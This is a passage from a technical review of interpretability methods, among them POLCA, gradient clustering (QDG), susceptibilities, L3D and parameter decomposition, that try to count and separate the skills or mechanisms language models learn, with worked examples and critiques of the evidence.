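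The probability of the right token usually stayed low and then jumped between two saved versions of the model. The step at which this happened varied widely between seeds. Larger models tended to learn earlier. All ten runs at 160 million parameters and all ten at 410 million learned to repeat the sequence, but some smaller models never did.

A jump in performance can involve many components. To see what had changed, the researchers took attention patterns from the model just after a jump and inserted them into the model just before it. Replacing the patterns of up to 16 heads recovered most of the improvement. In the sequence-repetition task, one important head had learned to attend to the preceding token and another to the token to be copied, and the model needed both.

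Two features of this experiment make the learning look more abrupt than it was. First, the saved versions were mostly 1,000 steps apart, or about 2 billion tokens of training text. Second, probability is an exponential function of loss. If a token's loss fell steadily from 10 bits to zero, its probability would still be only 3 per cent at the halfway point, and would reach 50 per cent when a single bit of loss remained. This is a version of the problem Schaeffer and colleagues had described.

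A second experiment by Baherwani and colleagues avoided the problem by measuring loss. They trained a one-layer transformer to produce 16 bits, each the parity of three input bits. The loss on each output bit dropped suddenly, at different times and in an order that varied with the seed. One drop came just as two heads began attending to the right input bits. When the researchers artificially raised attention to the correct positions, the model learned the whole task smoothly and almost at once, so the sudden drops reflected the difficulty of finding where to attend.

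Their most useful result for counting mechanisms comes from comparing different prompts for the same task. A single model often learned two copying prompts at different steps. In seven runs at 410 million parameters, the researchers listed the 16 heads that mattered most for each prompt. On average, six heads were on both lists, and their measure of overlap was nearly five times the level expected by chance. In one run, however, only two heads were shared. The researchers suggested the model might have a common procedure for copying, plus separate circuits that decide when to use it. If so, the number of jumps would overstate the number of copying mechanisms.

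### Gradual progress behind a sudden drop

A network may make progress on a skill for a long time before its loss on that skill drops suddenly. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) shows this for sparse parity, the problem from which Michaud and colleagues later built their subtasks. In one example, a network had to learn the parity of three bits out of 50. Its error usually stayed at the level of guessing for most of training, then fell rapidly to zero.

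Barak and colleagues found evidence against the idea that training searches at random until it finds the right bits. If it did, a few lucky runs should succeed almost immediately, but none did in a million runs. The time a run needed also depended mainly on the network's starting values, and much less on the random examples it saw.

They traced the slow progress to the gradient. For a single neuron whose weights all start at 1, they calculated the average gradient exactly. It is slightly larger for the bits that matter, so each step tends to strengthen those connections a little more than the others. The output remains useless until those connections are strong enough. In trained networks, the largest change in any weight since the start of training grew steadily while the loss and accuracy stayed flat. For an idealised network, they proved that the error is at least 49 per cent for nearly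 all the time before the network succeeds.

In some wide networks with a different activation function, the error fell steadily from the start, without the plateau. Whether a skill appears suddenly therefore depends partly on the architecture.

Even in the toy problem that inspired much of the quantization model, a skill forms gradually, although its effect on performance is discrete. In a January 2026 essay, Michaud offers a fallback, the weak quanta hypothesis, which does not require every skill to appear abruptly. A behaviour could still have many circuits under this version.

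The shape of the loss curve would not reveal whether a model had learned its skills suddenly or slowly. Suppose that the loss on tokens using quantum k shrinks smoothly with the number of training steps S, as e^(−c · p_k · S), where c is a constant. The mean reducible loss is then proportional to

Σ p_k · e^(−c · p_k · S)

This sum is nearly the same as the one in Hutter's model of memorised items. It falls as S^(−α/(α+1)), the same exponent that follows from sudden learning in the quantization model.

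### Splitting a token's loss into several curves

If most tokens are polygenic, even a perfect record of each token's loss mixes the effects of several skills. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) developed a method for separating them in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*. The method, POLCA (Projection Oriented Loss Change Allocation), divides each change in a token's loss according to the direction in which the parameters moved. It has four steps:

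1. *Choose directions.* At regular intervals in training, compute the direction in parameter space along which the average loss curves most sharply. This is the top eigenvector of the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. Each new direction must be perpendicular to those already chosen. Discard any direction along which the average loss rises over training, since it probably reflects oscillation.
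2. *Split the loss changes.* Between two neighbouring checkpoints, the parameters move by some amount Δθ. If g is the gradient of the loss on one token, the part of its loss change due to direction b is roughly (b · g) × (b · Δθ). The full method adds a small correction for curvature.
3. *Build the curves.* Add up these parts over training, which gives each token a separate loss curve for every direction.
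4. *Cluster the curves.* For each direction, leave out the tokens whose curve rises overall, and group the rest by the shape of their curves.

Suppose movement in one direction lowers a token's loss by 0.2 while movement in another raises it by 0.1. The ordinary loss curve shows only the net fall of 0.1, but POLCA records both changes. It clusters each direction separately, so a polygenic token can belong to several groups.

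Kangaslahti and colleagues first tried this on a three-layer transformer that learned to add three-digit numbers. They followed 5,000 output digits along 50 directions. Clustering the ordinary loss curves largely separated the digits by position (thousands, hundreds, tens and units). It did not separate digits that needed a carry from those that didn't, but POLCA did. The table compares POLCA with two other ways of splitting the loss, by individual parameters and by random directions.

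| Curves used for clustering | Highest share of carries in any cluster | Clusters with a hidden breakthrough |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 51% | 0% |
| Loss split by individual parameters | 79% | 2% |
| Loss split by random directions | 90% | 3% |
| POLCA | 97% | 36% |

When the digits of the two numbers are random, nearly half of the tens and hundreds digits need a carry, so digit position alone would give about 51 per cent. The best POLCA cluster also contained 74 per cent of the relevant carries, excluding tokens that the clustering algorithm treated as outliers.

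The 97 per cent figure is the best result from many clusters over many directions, whereas the ordinary loss curves were clustered only once. Random directions, which are a fairer comparison, reached 90 per cent, so much of the improvement comes from splitting the loss at all rather than from choosing directions by curvature.

The choice of directions matters more for hidden breakthroughs. A cluster counts as having one if its curves reach their greatest acceleration, on average, after step 1,000, when the ordinary loss has levelled off. Even a very gradual curve has a point of greatest acceleration, so this measure shows that POLCA finds late changes hidden in the ordinary loss, but not that those changes are sudden.

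The researchers then trained a three-layer model with 40 million parameters on English Wikipedia and followed 12,600 tokens. They kept 26 of 30 directions, and 22 of those had at least one cluster with a simple grammatical description. For example, one cluster contained predictions of "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence, and another contained noun phrases that rename the noun before them. By contrast, clustering the ordinary loss curves revealed only one fairly simple skill, which was continuing nouns that consist of several tokens. It revealed no breakthroughs except very early in training.

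The test for a simple description was lenient. A cluster passed if one or two parts of speech accounted for 70 per cent of its tokens, or of the tokens at one of the three positions before them. Nouns and punctuation are so common in English that some clusters might pass without sharing a skill. The test would also miss any skill unrelated to grammar.

Neither experiment shows that a cluster corresponds to a separate mechanism. The carry cluster shows that the loss on those digits changed in a similar way along one direction, but a researcher would still have to find the components responsible and ablate them. One direction may also combine several concepts. Kangaslahti and colleagues thought that non-perpendicular directions might separate them better, and sparse decompositions of gradients take this idea further. Applying the method to larger models would require a way to choose directions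 with less compute, and probably fewer checkpoints, which would make the curves used for clustering less detailed.

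## Clustering tokens by their gradients

Kangaslahti and colleagues grouped tokens by how their losses changed over a whole training run. An earlier method, Quanta Discovery from Gradients (QDG), needs only the finished model. Michaud and colleagues proposed it in the same paper as the quantization model. QDG groups tokens whose per-token gradients point in similar directions, in the hope that each group will correspond to one quantum. Circuit researchers usually choose a behaviour or an attention head and try to explain it. Michaud and colleagues wanted an automatic way to find out what was worth explaining.

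### Why similar gradients might indicate a shared mechanism

Suppose a model continues numbered lists with one set of parameters and places commas with another. Slightly changing the comma parameters doesn't affect a list prediction, so the gradient for that prediction is close to zero in those parameters. The gradients for two list predictions both have their large entries among the list parameters, and may well point the same way. The gradients for a list prediction and a comma prediction hardly overlap. On this reasoning, Michaud and colleagues used gradient similarity as a stand-in for similarity of mechanism, though they called it crude.

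Later work gives the idea some support. *Gradient Atoms* (Rosser, 2026) cites an experiment in which clusters of gradients matched known functional groups with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 98.7 per cent. But the model may not handle all the examples in a functional group in the same way.

Two predictions can also share a mechanism and have very different gradients. For example, a parameter might raise the score of a full stop at the end of a clause. Increasing it lowers the loss where a full stop follows and raises the loss where a comma follows, so the two predictions' gradients for that parameter have opposite signs.

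A more general problem is that the gradient depends on which token was the right answer, whatever mechanism produced it. For one weight matrix at one position in the text, the gradient is the product of two lists of numbers. One list contains the activations entering the matrix. The other is the error signal, which gives the rate at which the loss would change with each of the matrix's outputs. Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions agree, from 1 for the same direction through 0 for perpendicular ones to −1 for opposite ones. For two gradients of this kind,

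cos(gradients) = cos(activations) · cos(error signals)

The error signal starts at the logits. Its entry for the correct token is −(1 − p), where p is the probability the model gave that token, and its entry for any other token is that token's probability. The cosine between the starting signals of two predictions is therefore at least 0.5 if they have the same correct token and at most 0.5 if they don't. The signal changes as it passes back through the layers, but predictions of the same token start out more alike.

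### From gradients to clusters

QDG has six steps:

1. Select a set of tokens, each with the text before it.
2. For each token, compute the gradient of the model's loss with respect to its parameters, and write it as one long vector g.
3. Divide each gradient by its length, so that all have length 1.
4. Compute the cosine similarity of every pair, which is now simply the sum of the products of their entries.
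5. Convert each cosine c into an angular similarity, 1 − arccos(c)/π. This is 1 for identical directions, 0.5 for perpendicular ones and 0 for opposite ones.
6. Apply spectral clustering to the table of angular similarities.

Spectral clustering treats the tokens as points in a network, where each link is weighted by the similarity between the two tokens it joins. It computes a few eigenvectors of a matrix derived from these weights, which capture the main patterns of similarity, and uses each token's entries in those eigenvectors as its coordinates. The k-means algorithm then sorts the tokens into k groups with similar coordinates, for a value of k that the analyst chooses.

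A made-up model with three parameters illustrates the procedure. Its first two parameters belong to a mechanism for numbered lists, and the third belongs to a mechanism for commas.

| Token | Gradient | Length | Gradient after step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 4, 0) | 5 | (0.6, 0.8, 0) |
| B | (0.08, 0.06, 0) | 0.1 | (0.8, 0.6, 0) |
| C | (0, 0, 2) | 2 | (0, 0, 1) |
| D | (0, 3, 4) | 5 | (0, 0.6, 0.8) |

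A's gradient is 50 times as long as B's, perhaps because the model predicted B with much more confidence. Step 3 removes that difference. The cosine of A and B is then 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96, an angle of about 16 degrees. The six pairs have these similarities:

| Pair | Cosine | Angular similarity |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| A and C | 0 | 0.50 |
| A and D | 0.48 | 0.66 |
| B and C | 0 | 0.50 |
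| B and D | 0.36 | 0.62 |
| C and D | 0.80 | 0.80 |

With k = 2, spectral clustering correctly groups A with B, and it groups C with D. But D is a polygenic token that depends on both mechanisms, and the result doesn't show its partial similarity to A and B. With k = 3, D could form its own group, which a reader might mistake for a third mechanism.

Unrelated tokens still have an angular similarity of about 0.5, and these similarities add up when there are many tokens. If QDG sorts 10,000 tokens into 400 clusters, the average cluster has 25 members. Even if every pair in such a cluster had a similarity of 0.9, a token's similarities to the other members would total about 22, against roughly 5,000 for its similarities to all the tokens outside the cluster. Spectral clustering can still find the cluster if the outside similarities are nearly equal, because they then form a uniform background.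 Noise in those similarities makes small clusters harder to find.

### The main run

Michaud and colleagues ran QDG on the smallest Pythia model, which has 19 million parameters outside its embeddings. They chose 10,000 tokens from the test portion of the Pile, the collection of text on which EleutherAI trained the Pythia models. The model's loss on each token was below 0.1 nats, which means it gave the correct token a probability above 90 per cent. They set this limit because the model may have no mechanism for predicting tokens it cannot predict well, and because they thought tokens with very low loss were more likely to be monogenic.

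The researchers used only the gradients of parameters inside the attention and MLP blocks. They left out the embedding and unembedding parameters, which convert tokens into activations and activations into logits, because these are numerous and their gradients may reflect the input and output tokens more than the computation between them. They also left out the layer-norm parameters, which rescale activations, because their gradients had seemed less informative in toy experiments.

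Leaving out the unembedding gradients can't entirely remove the influence of the output token. The error signal passes back through the unembedding, so the output token still affects the gradients in all the earlier layers.

A further filter removed tokens that induction could predict. The researchers excluded a token if it and the two tokens before it had appeared as a sequence earlier in the text. They acknowledged that this would miss some cases. They added the filter partly to leave room for less common skills and partly because QDG had trouble clustering the induction cases together in early experiments.

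That difficulty raises a doubt about whether the method groups tokens by mechanism. Induction is one of the few mechanisms that researchers understood well enough in 2023 to use as a check, and it can help predict any token. A method that groups tokens by mechanism should put many induction predictions together. The failure is what one would expect if the output token dominated the gradients, since that would tend to scatter these predictions across clusters. Michaud and colleagues did not explain the failure, however, and Pythia may use more than one mechanism for copying.

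The run took a few hours on one A100 data-centre GPU, and the researchers repeated it only a handful of times. The gradients for 10,000 tokens contain about 190 billion numbers, and there are about 50 million pairs to compare. Doubling the number of tokens would quadruple the number of pairs, so applying QDG to a large model, or to enough text to find rare skills, would take a lot of computation.

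### What the clusters contain

Michaud and colleagues mainly examined clusters from a run with k = 400. One of the best contains predictions that continue a numerical sequence. The right answers are different numbers, so a shared output token cannot explain the grouping. Another contains newlines in text with a limited line width, such as an email that breaks every line after about 70 characters. To predict these newlines, a model needs some measure of how long the previous lines were and how long the current one is so far.

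Most clusters are less striking. Their tokens usually share a single right answer, though the researchers judged by inspection that the model generally predicted it for a coherent reason. In the interview *Eric Michaud on Scaling, Grokking and Quantum Interpretability*, Michaud gave two examples: the "t" that completes "don't", and the comma after "however". Even a small model learns such regularities, and each could plausibly be a quantum. They could also be entries in one general table of common word sequences, much as Hutter's learner uses the same lookup for every stored item.

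Michaud himself describes some clusters as junk. QDG has to assign every token to a cluster, including tokens that resemble nothing else in the sample. He said that perhaps 200 of the 400 clusters were usable, but this was an offhand estimate. The published examples are a selection, so they do not show what proportion of the clusters is coherent.

The newline cluster has some independent support. In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) grouped tokens in an even smaller Pythia model by how its attention heads respond when a token receives slightly more weight in the training data, and they also found a cluster for newlines in text of limited width. The two methods are somewhat related, however. Gordon and colleagues note that they would be formally connected if the loss landscape were nondegenerate, which roughly means that every small change to the parameters would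 affect the loss. In real networks, many such changes don't affect the loss, so the methods need not agree in general.

Michaud and colleagues also tried QDG on TinyStories-33M, a model trained on simple children's stories. They again clustered 10,000 tokens into 400 groups, but allowed a loss of up to 1 bit, meaning the model gave the correct token a probability of at least one half. Many clusters reflected set phrases. One consisted of "time" after "Once upon a". Another contained commas after expressions of time such as "A few moments later", and a third contained the quotation mark that opens a character's speech.

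The most interesting cluster in this run contained nouns that had already appeared in the story, such as "door", "wagon" and "letter". The predicted words differ, but the predictions may all depend on finding the right object in the preceding text. The cluster is weaker evidence for one mechanism than it looks, because a model could choose among nouns by grammar, by meaning or by how recently each one occurred. The researchers identified the pattern by reading the examples and did not trace how the model made the predictions.

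The same limitation applies to the main run. Michaud and colleagues presented the clusters as examples of skills for others to study. They did not test whether disabling the components behind one prediction in a cluster damaged the others. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) came closer to such a test. It applied variants of QDG to Pythia-70M, which is the same model under a name that counts its embedding parameters. The variants compared activations, gradients or both, and an automated method then produced a circuit for each cluster. Some of the results involved induction and succession (continuing an ordered sequence). But the paper described evaluating its clusters and circuits as an important open problem.

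### Cluster sizes and the power law

If each cluster contained all the sampled tokens that use one quantum, its size would be proportional to that quantum's use frequency. The quantization model predicts that this frequency falls with rank k as k^−(α+1), so a plot of cluster size against rank on logarithmic axes should be a straight line with a slope of −(α+1). The parameter exponent of 0.083 for the Pythia models implies a slope of about −1.08.

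The measured slope depends on the number of clusters. Since there was no principled way to choose that number, Michaud and colleagues repeated the clustering with many values of k and plotted a size curve for each. Some of the curves did not look much like power laws. The researchers then measured the slope of the outer edge, or envelope, of all the curves between ranks 100 and 1,000 and got about −1.24.

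The measured slope differs from the predicted −1.08 by 0.16. "The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" estimates the method's uncertainty at 0.2 or more, and so treats the result as roughly compatible with the theory. But by that standard, any slope between −0.88 and −1.28 would have been compatible.

The error greatly affects the estimated number of quanta. A slope of −1.24 corresponds to α = 0.24. On an unlimited list with that exponent, about 8,400 quanta would cover 90 per cent of uses, compared with 630 billion for α = 0.083. If the measured slope is wrong by 0.2, the 8,400 could be as low as 110 or higher than 10^24. The cluster sizes therefore cannot usefully estimate how many mechanisms an explanation would need.

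A slope near −1 might also have nothing to do with quanta. Word frequencies in ordinary text are roughly proportional to 1/rank (Zipf's law). Most QDG clusters contain predictions of a single token, so their sizes could partly reflect how common those tokens are. The filters for low loss and induction change the frequencies, and their effect on the slope is hard to predict. One could test this explanation by grouping the same 10,000 tokens by their correct answers alone and measuring the slope in the same way. If that slope were also near −1.24, the gradients would have added little to this part of the evidence.

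### A test with known skills

Michaud and colleagues also tested QDG on multitask sparse parity, where they knew the right clusters. They trained a network with one hidden layer of 500 neurons on 500 subtasks with α = 0.4, so the true slope was −1.4. They then took 10,000 inputs on which the network's loss was almost zero and clustered the gradients for those inputs, this time including all the network's parameters.

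On average, two inputs from the same subtask had more similar gradients than two from different subtasks, so the gradients did contain information about the subtasks. But the envelope of the size curves had a slope of only about −1.1. Taken at face value, this would put α at 0.1 instead of 0.4.

A perfect clustering would have put about 3,450 of the 10,000 inputs in the largest cluster and only five or six in the cluster at rank 100. Spectral clustering tends to favour clusters of more similar size, so it may have split the largest subtasks and merged some of the smallest, and both errors would flatten the curve. Measuring the share of inputs in each cluster that come from a single subtask would be a more direct check, but the published test concerns the similarities and the slope.

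To study the error more closely, the researchers built a statistical toy model with up to 1,000 subtasks. Each subtask had an average gradient, drawn at random in d dimensions, and each token's gradient was that average plus random noise. Subtask sizes followed a power law with a known slope. They varied the number of dimensions, the amount of noise and the number of clusters, and compared the resulting size curves with those from Pythia.

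The best match came with 1,000 dimensions and noise twice as large as the typical entry of an average gradient. In that setting, the expected cosine between the gradients of two tokens is only about 0.2 if they come from the same subtask, and near zero if they don't. If Pythia's gradients are similarly noisy, tokens that use the same quantum may have only slightly similar gradients, even when each token depends on a single quantum.

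The envelope was more stable than the individual curves. As the researchers varied the true slope from −0.8 to −1.5, the envelope's slope changed with it, with errors of around 0.2. They based their uncertainty estimate on these errors. But the error was about 0.3 on sparse parity, where the skills are separate by design, and language is unlikely to be easier.

QDG also produced too shallow a slope on sparse parity, but a steeper slope than the theory predicts for Pythia. If the method flattened both curves by the same amount, the true slope for Pythia would be about −1.5, well outside the range that the researchers treated as a success. The bias may be different in a language model, so −1.5 should not be read as a corrected estimate. But the possibility of a bias this large makes the agreement between the measured slope of −1.24 and the predicted −1.08 poor evidence for the power law.

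### From clusters to mechanisms

The main run is better evidence that coherent groups exist. Without task labels or descriptions, QDG found many sets of predictions that people can describe in a few words, and some of these sets include predictions of different output tokens. One would hope to see such sets if a small language model had many distinct skills.

Spectral clustering returns as many clusters as the analyst requests, so a run with k = 400 cannot show that the model has 400 skills. A larger k might separate two mechanisms that a smaller k had merged, or it might split one mechanism according to the tokens it predicts. Coherent cluster descriptions don't show which has happened, since a narrow cluster like "commas after *however*" and a broad one like "commas after introductory words" are both coherent.

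QDG assigns each token to exactly one cluster, but most tokens in ordinary text are probably polygenic. It might therefore find clusters for common combinations of mechanisms instead of the mechanisms themselves, which would make the count too high. The count could also be too low if one mechanism affected the gradients so strongly that it hid differences in the others.

QDG samples only tokens that the model predicts well, which limits what it can find. Most of a model's mean loss comes from tokens that it predicts badly. A mechanism that raises the probability of the right answer on such tokens from 1 per cent to 10 per cent could reduce the mean loss a good deal, but QDG could miss it because those tokens are not in the sample. QDG is also likely to miss rare skills. A quantum that affects one eligible token in 100,000 has about a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a sample of 10,000.

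The run's main limitation as evidence about circuit multiplicity is that it did not start from behaviours. Separate clusters for "don't" and for numbered lists show only that a model has more than one skill, which is not in dispute. To find out whether a behaviour such as addition or copying has several mechanisms, researchers would have to collect varied prompts for it, see how their gradients cluster, and then run transfer tests between the clusters.

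*Gradient Atoms* comes somewhat closer to this question and lets an example belong to more than one group. Rosser fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 on 5,000 pairs of instructions and responses, adjusting about 2.2 million added parameters. The method computes one gradient for each whole pair, corrects it because the loss is much more sensitive to some directions than to others, and writes it as a sum of a few directions, which Rosser calls atoms, from a dictionary of 500. An atom typically applied to about 100 of the 5,000 examples, so an average example would draw on roughly ten atoms.

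Most atoms were hard to interpret. Rosser measured each atom's coherence as the average cosine similarity between the original gradients of the 20 examples in which it was strongest. Only 43 of the 500 atoms had a coherence above 0.1, and five had one above 0.5. Those five corresponded to short factual questions, grammar editing, yes-or-no classification, simple arithmetic and classification into several categories. Rosser regarded most of the rest as noise or overly broad mixtures.

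An atom with low coherence can still be useful. Rosser changed the model's parameters along an atom for bulleted lists, which had a coherence of only 0.103, and the share of answers with such lists rose from 33 to 94 per cent. Changing the parameters in the opposite direction reduced the share to zero. The atom for yes-or-no classification had a coherence of 0.647 but increased the share of such answers by at most 12 percentage points. These tests show that a direction found in gradients can affect behaviour, which QDG's clusters alone did not establish.

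Among the more coherent atoms, three concerned grammar correction and five concerned writing code. Rosser suggested that atoms sharing a task might reflect differences in sentence complexity or programming language family. This resembles circuit multiplicity, but the number of atoms depends on the settings. With a weaker penalty on using many atoms at once, a typical atom covered about half of the examples, and only about 20 atoms had a coherence above 0.1.

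Rosser moved the model's parameters along one of the code atoms. At most, this reduced the share of answers with a block of code from 42 to 28 per cent. The other code atoms might represent separate mechanisms that still worked, or the change might have been too weak or poorly aimed to disable a single shared mechanism. Measuring the effect separately on each kind of code would help to tell these explanations apart.

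## Later ways of sorting a model's computations

QDG puts every token in exactly one cluster, and Michaud and colleagues did not check whether the tokens in a cluster share a mechanism. Later researchers have tried to fix both weaknesses. Some still cluster tokens, but compare them in a different way or trace a circuit for each cluster. Others split gradients, or the model's weights, into parts that can combine on a single input. With any of these methods, it would be good evidence that one mechanism produces a group of predictions if disabling some part of the model spoiled those predictions and left most others intact. Few of the methods have been tested this way.

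### A circuit for every cluster

The pipeline in *Sparse Feature Circuits* starts with raw text and ends with a circuit for each cluster. It has three stages:

1. *Choose tokens.* As in QDG, take tokens that the model, here Pythia-70M, predicts well, and leave out those that induction could predict.
2. *Cluster them.* Describe each token by the model's activations, by its SAE features, by the estimated effect of each component on the prediction, or by its gradient. Group the tokens with similar descriptions.
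3. *Find a circuit for each cluster.* Estimate how much the log-probability of the right token would change if each SAE feature were set to zero. Average these effects over the cluster, and keep the features and connections with the largest ones.

For gradient clustering, the researchers used 100,000 tokens, ten times as many as in QDG's main run. They compressed each gradient to 30,000 numbers with a random projection and applied k-means directly, so they didn't have to compute a similarity for every pair of tokens. Altogether they produced thousands of circuits.

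People can often say what each node responds to, because the nodes are SAE features rather than whole attention heads. The autoencoders miss 1 to 15 per cent of the variation in the activations, so the researchers added the missing part to the circuits as separate nodes. On sentences that test subject–verb agreement, fewer than 100 nodes explained most of the model's performance, whereas explaining half took about 1,500 neurons. These faithfulness scores don't cover the circuits for clusters.

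Two of the clusters looked like single skills until the researchers read their circuits. In cluster 475, the model predicts "to" before a verb. The circuit first detects words such as "remember" and "require", which often lead to an infinitive, and then splits into two branches. One handles verbs and adjectives that "to" can follow directly, as in "They were excited to". The other handles objects that come before "to", as in "They asked us to". Both branches affect the output in the last layer without fully merging.

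Cluster 382 contains the next items of numbered sequences. Its circuit includes general succession features, which advance many different numbers and letters by one, and narrow induction features, which respond to a particular number after a repeated word, such as the 3 in "Chapter 3 … Chapter". In a later layer, the two kinds combine into a feature that specifically promotes 4.

The researchers describe both clusters as unions of distinct mechanisms. In the "to" cluster, the branches seem to serve different sentences, which would mean that a single narrow cluster contains several circuits. In the number cluster, both kinds of feature contribute to the same prediction, so the token is polygenic and one circuit could cover the whole cluster. A transfer test between "excited to" and "asked us to" would show how separate the branches are. Without one, the evidence comes from reading a circuit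 averaged over the whole cluster. Even so, a cluster with one output token and a simple description can evidently contain more than one computation, so there may be more mechanisms than clusters.

### Grouping tokens by how attention heads respond

Gordon and colleagues compared tokens by their susceptibilities, which measure how a model's components would respond if a token became slightly more common in the training data. To estimate them, the researchers sampled many versions of Pythia-14M with weights close to the trained ones. In each version, they recorded a quantity φ tied to one attention head and the loss ℓ on one token. The head's susceptibility to that token is

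χ = −Cov(φ, ℓ − L)

where L is the mean loss over all the data, and the covariance is taken across the sampled versions. A value far from zero means that variations in the head go together with variations in that particular prediction. Each token thus has a profile with one number per head. The MLP blocks have no entries of their own, so the profiles reflect MLP computations only indirectly.

The sample consisted of 780,000 tokens, 60,000 from each of 13 parts of the Pile, including computer code, legal documents and scientific papers. The researchers linked each token to the tokens with the most similar profiles, then searched the resulting network for well-separated groups. They measured separation by conductance:

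conductance(S) = (weight of the links leaving S) / (total weight of the links of S's members)

If a group's links have a total weight of 1,000, and links with a weight of 100 lead outside the group, its conductance is 0.1. For a random set of tokens, nearly all links lead outside, so the conductance is close to 1. The search starts from one token, looks for a group with low conductance around it, removes that group and starts again elsewhere. Unlike QDG, it doesn't need the number of clusters to be set in advance, and it can leave out tokens that belong to no clear group.

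This search found 510 clusters. The smallest of the published examples has 60 tokens, all dashes used as separators, while a cluster of prepositions has 7,071. A language model described the clusters, and the researchers reviewed its descriptions. For most clusters in a random sample of 30, they judged that a single theme described more than 90 per cent of the tokens.

The clusters depend less on the predicted token than QDG's do. An asterisk that means multiplication and an asterisk that marks italics fall into different clusters. Conversely, one cluster contains the letters h, u, y, o and w as variables after a multiplication sign, and another contains "will", "must", "should" and "would" after a subject. Gordon and colleagues take this as evidence that the profiles reflect how the model computes a prediction.

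Their theory allows a weaker reading of the clusters. They describe the relation between contexts and next tokens as a sum of patterns, called modes, which they define from the data alone. A token's profile is then a sum of the model's responses to these modes, each weighted by how strongly the mode explains why the token follows its context. Two tokens that follow their contexts for similar reasons therefore have similar profiles, whatever machinery the model uses. A cluster shows that the model responds to a pattern in the text, but the same machinery could respond to several patterns.

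The 510 clusters also include several that look like parts of one skill. Multiplication signs have two clusters, the opening bracket of a function call has three, and the first words of sentences have at least three. HTML has many more, with separate clusters for the opening angle bracket, the tag name, attributes such as "class", the equals sign and the closing tag. If writing HTML counts as one behaviour, it uses more than a dozen clusters, but these are different steps in a sequence rather than several ways of doing the same thing, because each predicts a different part of the tag.

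The paper likens its modes to quanta and describes clustering by gradients as a related method. Gradients describe the loss at one setting of the parameters, while susceptibilities depend on how the loss varies over a region around that setting. Gordon and colleagues also used 78 times as many tokens as QDG's main run, which may be one reason they found more clusters that group different words by function.

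As an independent check, they compared the clusters with SAE features. A cluster counted as matched if some feature was unusually active on its tokens and inactive on other clusters' tokens. Of the 510 clusters, 259 (50.8 per cent) had a match. The features came from Pythia-70M, because suitable autoencoders for Pythia-14M were not available, so some of the mismatch may be due to differences between the models. Some may also arise because the clustering assigns each token to only one group, while several SAE features are usually active on a token.

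The researchers also checked whether the clusters hold in larger models. They kept each cluster's members fixed, computed new profiles with models of 31 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and measured conductance again. Conductance stayed well below 1 at every size. This shows that larger models respond to the same patterns, as expected if they keep the skills of smaller models, though they could use different circuits to do so.

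When Gordon and colleagues clustered the larger models from scratch, they found only 241 to 358 clusters. If each cluster were a skill, larger models would have fewer skills, which is hard to believe because they predict better. Gordon and colleagues suggest that susceptibilities are harder to estimate in larger models and that responses to additional modes may blur the boundaries between clusters. The number of clusters therefore depends on the measurement as well as the model.

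### Splitting gradients into parts

If most tokens are polygenic, a method should be able to put one token in several groups, as POLCA does. Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025), in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, developed L3D, which needs only the finished model and, unlike QDG, does not depend on the token that actually came next. For each input, L3D picks a second input at random and computes how the parameters would have to change to move the model's output on the first towards its output on the second.

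L3D then learns a fixed set of directions in parameter space, which the researchers call subnetworks, and approximates every such gradient g using only a few of them. Training reduces the relative error

‖g − ĝ‖ / ‖g‖

where ĝ is the approximation and the double bars denote length. In most of the experiments, the researchers let a tenth of the subnetworks contribute to an average input.

They tested L3D on four toy networks whose parts they knew in advance.

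| What the toy network does | Known parts | Subnetworks allowed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squeezes 5 inputs through 2 hidden units and restores them | 5 | 5 | One per input |
| Computes weighted sums of 10 inputs | 10 | 10 | One per input |
| Does the same with 30 inputs that are active in groups of 5 | 6 | 8 | One per group, 2 unused |
| Squares each of 5 inputs | 5 | 5 | One per input |

In the second network the parts overlap, because each parameter takes part in the calculations for many inputs. L3D still separated them, with an error of 6.4 per cent. To check what the parts do, the researchers moved the parameters of the first and last networks along one subnetwork, which changed the relevant output a lot and the others only slightly.

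L3D was also run on the squaring network with the wrong number of subnetworks. With three, it found only three of the five operations. With 10 and 15, the error fell and a few subnetworks went unused, but each one in use still served a single input. Some inputs presumably had several subnetworks, even though the network was built to perform only five operations.

A language model has no such answer key. Chrisman and colleagues divided one attention block of an 8-million-parameter TinyStories model into 100 subnetworks, a number they called relatively arbitrary. One mattered most for predicting "you" after "Thank", another for names after phrases like "Lily and", and a third for both "head" after "shook his" and "other" after "looked at each". The approximation left an error of 40 per cent. They discuss ten favourite subnetworks, but thought most of the hundred were interpretable.

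The third example shows why an interpretable subnetwork may not be a mechanism. "Shook his head" and "looked at each other" are set phrases, so the subnetwork could be a general device for completing them, or two unrelated associations combined because of the limit of 100. In the toy networks, changing the parameters helped to answer this kind of question, but the language-model results are qualitative and consist mainly of lists of affected texts and words.

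Gradient Atoms applies a similar decomposition to a larger model. Rosser found that its atoms sort examples by how the model responds rather than by topic, as a method that groups by operation should. For example, there are atoms for arithmetic, classification and editing, but none for science or history.

Bulleted and numbered lists had separate atoms, and Rosser took this to mean that the model formats them through different pathways. Moving the parameters along the atom for numbered lists reduced the share of answers containing a numbered list from 58 to 8 per cent. Showing that the pathways are separate would also require measuring the effect of this change on bulleted lists. If those disappeared too, the two atoms would probably share a mechanism. The published results give each atom's effect only on its own target, so they do not show whether the two list atoms share a mechanism, or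 whether the several atoms for grammar correction, or for code, do.

### Splitting the weights themselves

Gradients describe how a model would change, but the mechanisms it has already learned are in its weights. Parameter decomposition is therefore an attempt to write the weights as a sum of simpler components, so that the model uses only a few of them on each input. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) describes the first two versions. Attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD) divides the network into components that each have as many parameters as the network, and keeps only those with the most influence on each example. Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD) uses much smaller components and learns a function that predicts which ones matter for a given input.

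The small parts are easiest to understand for a single weight matrix W, which turns an input x into an output y. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) writes the reconstructed output as

y ≈ Σ g_c · (v_c · x) · u_c

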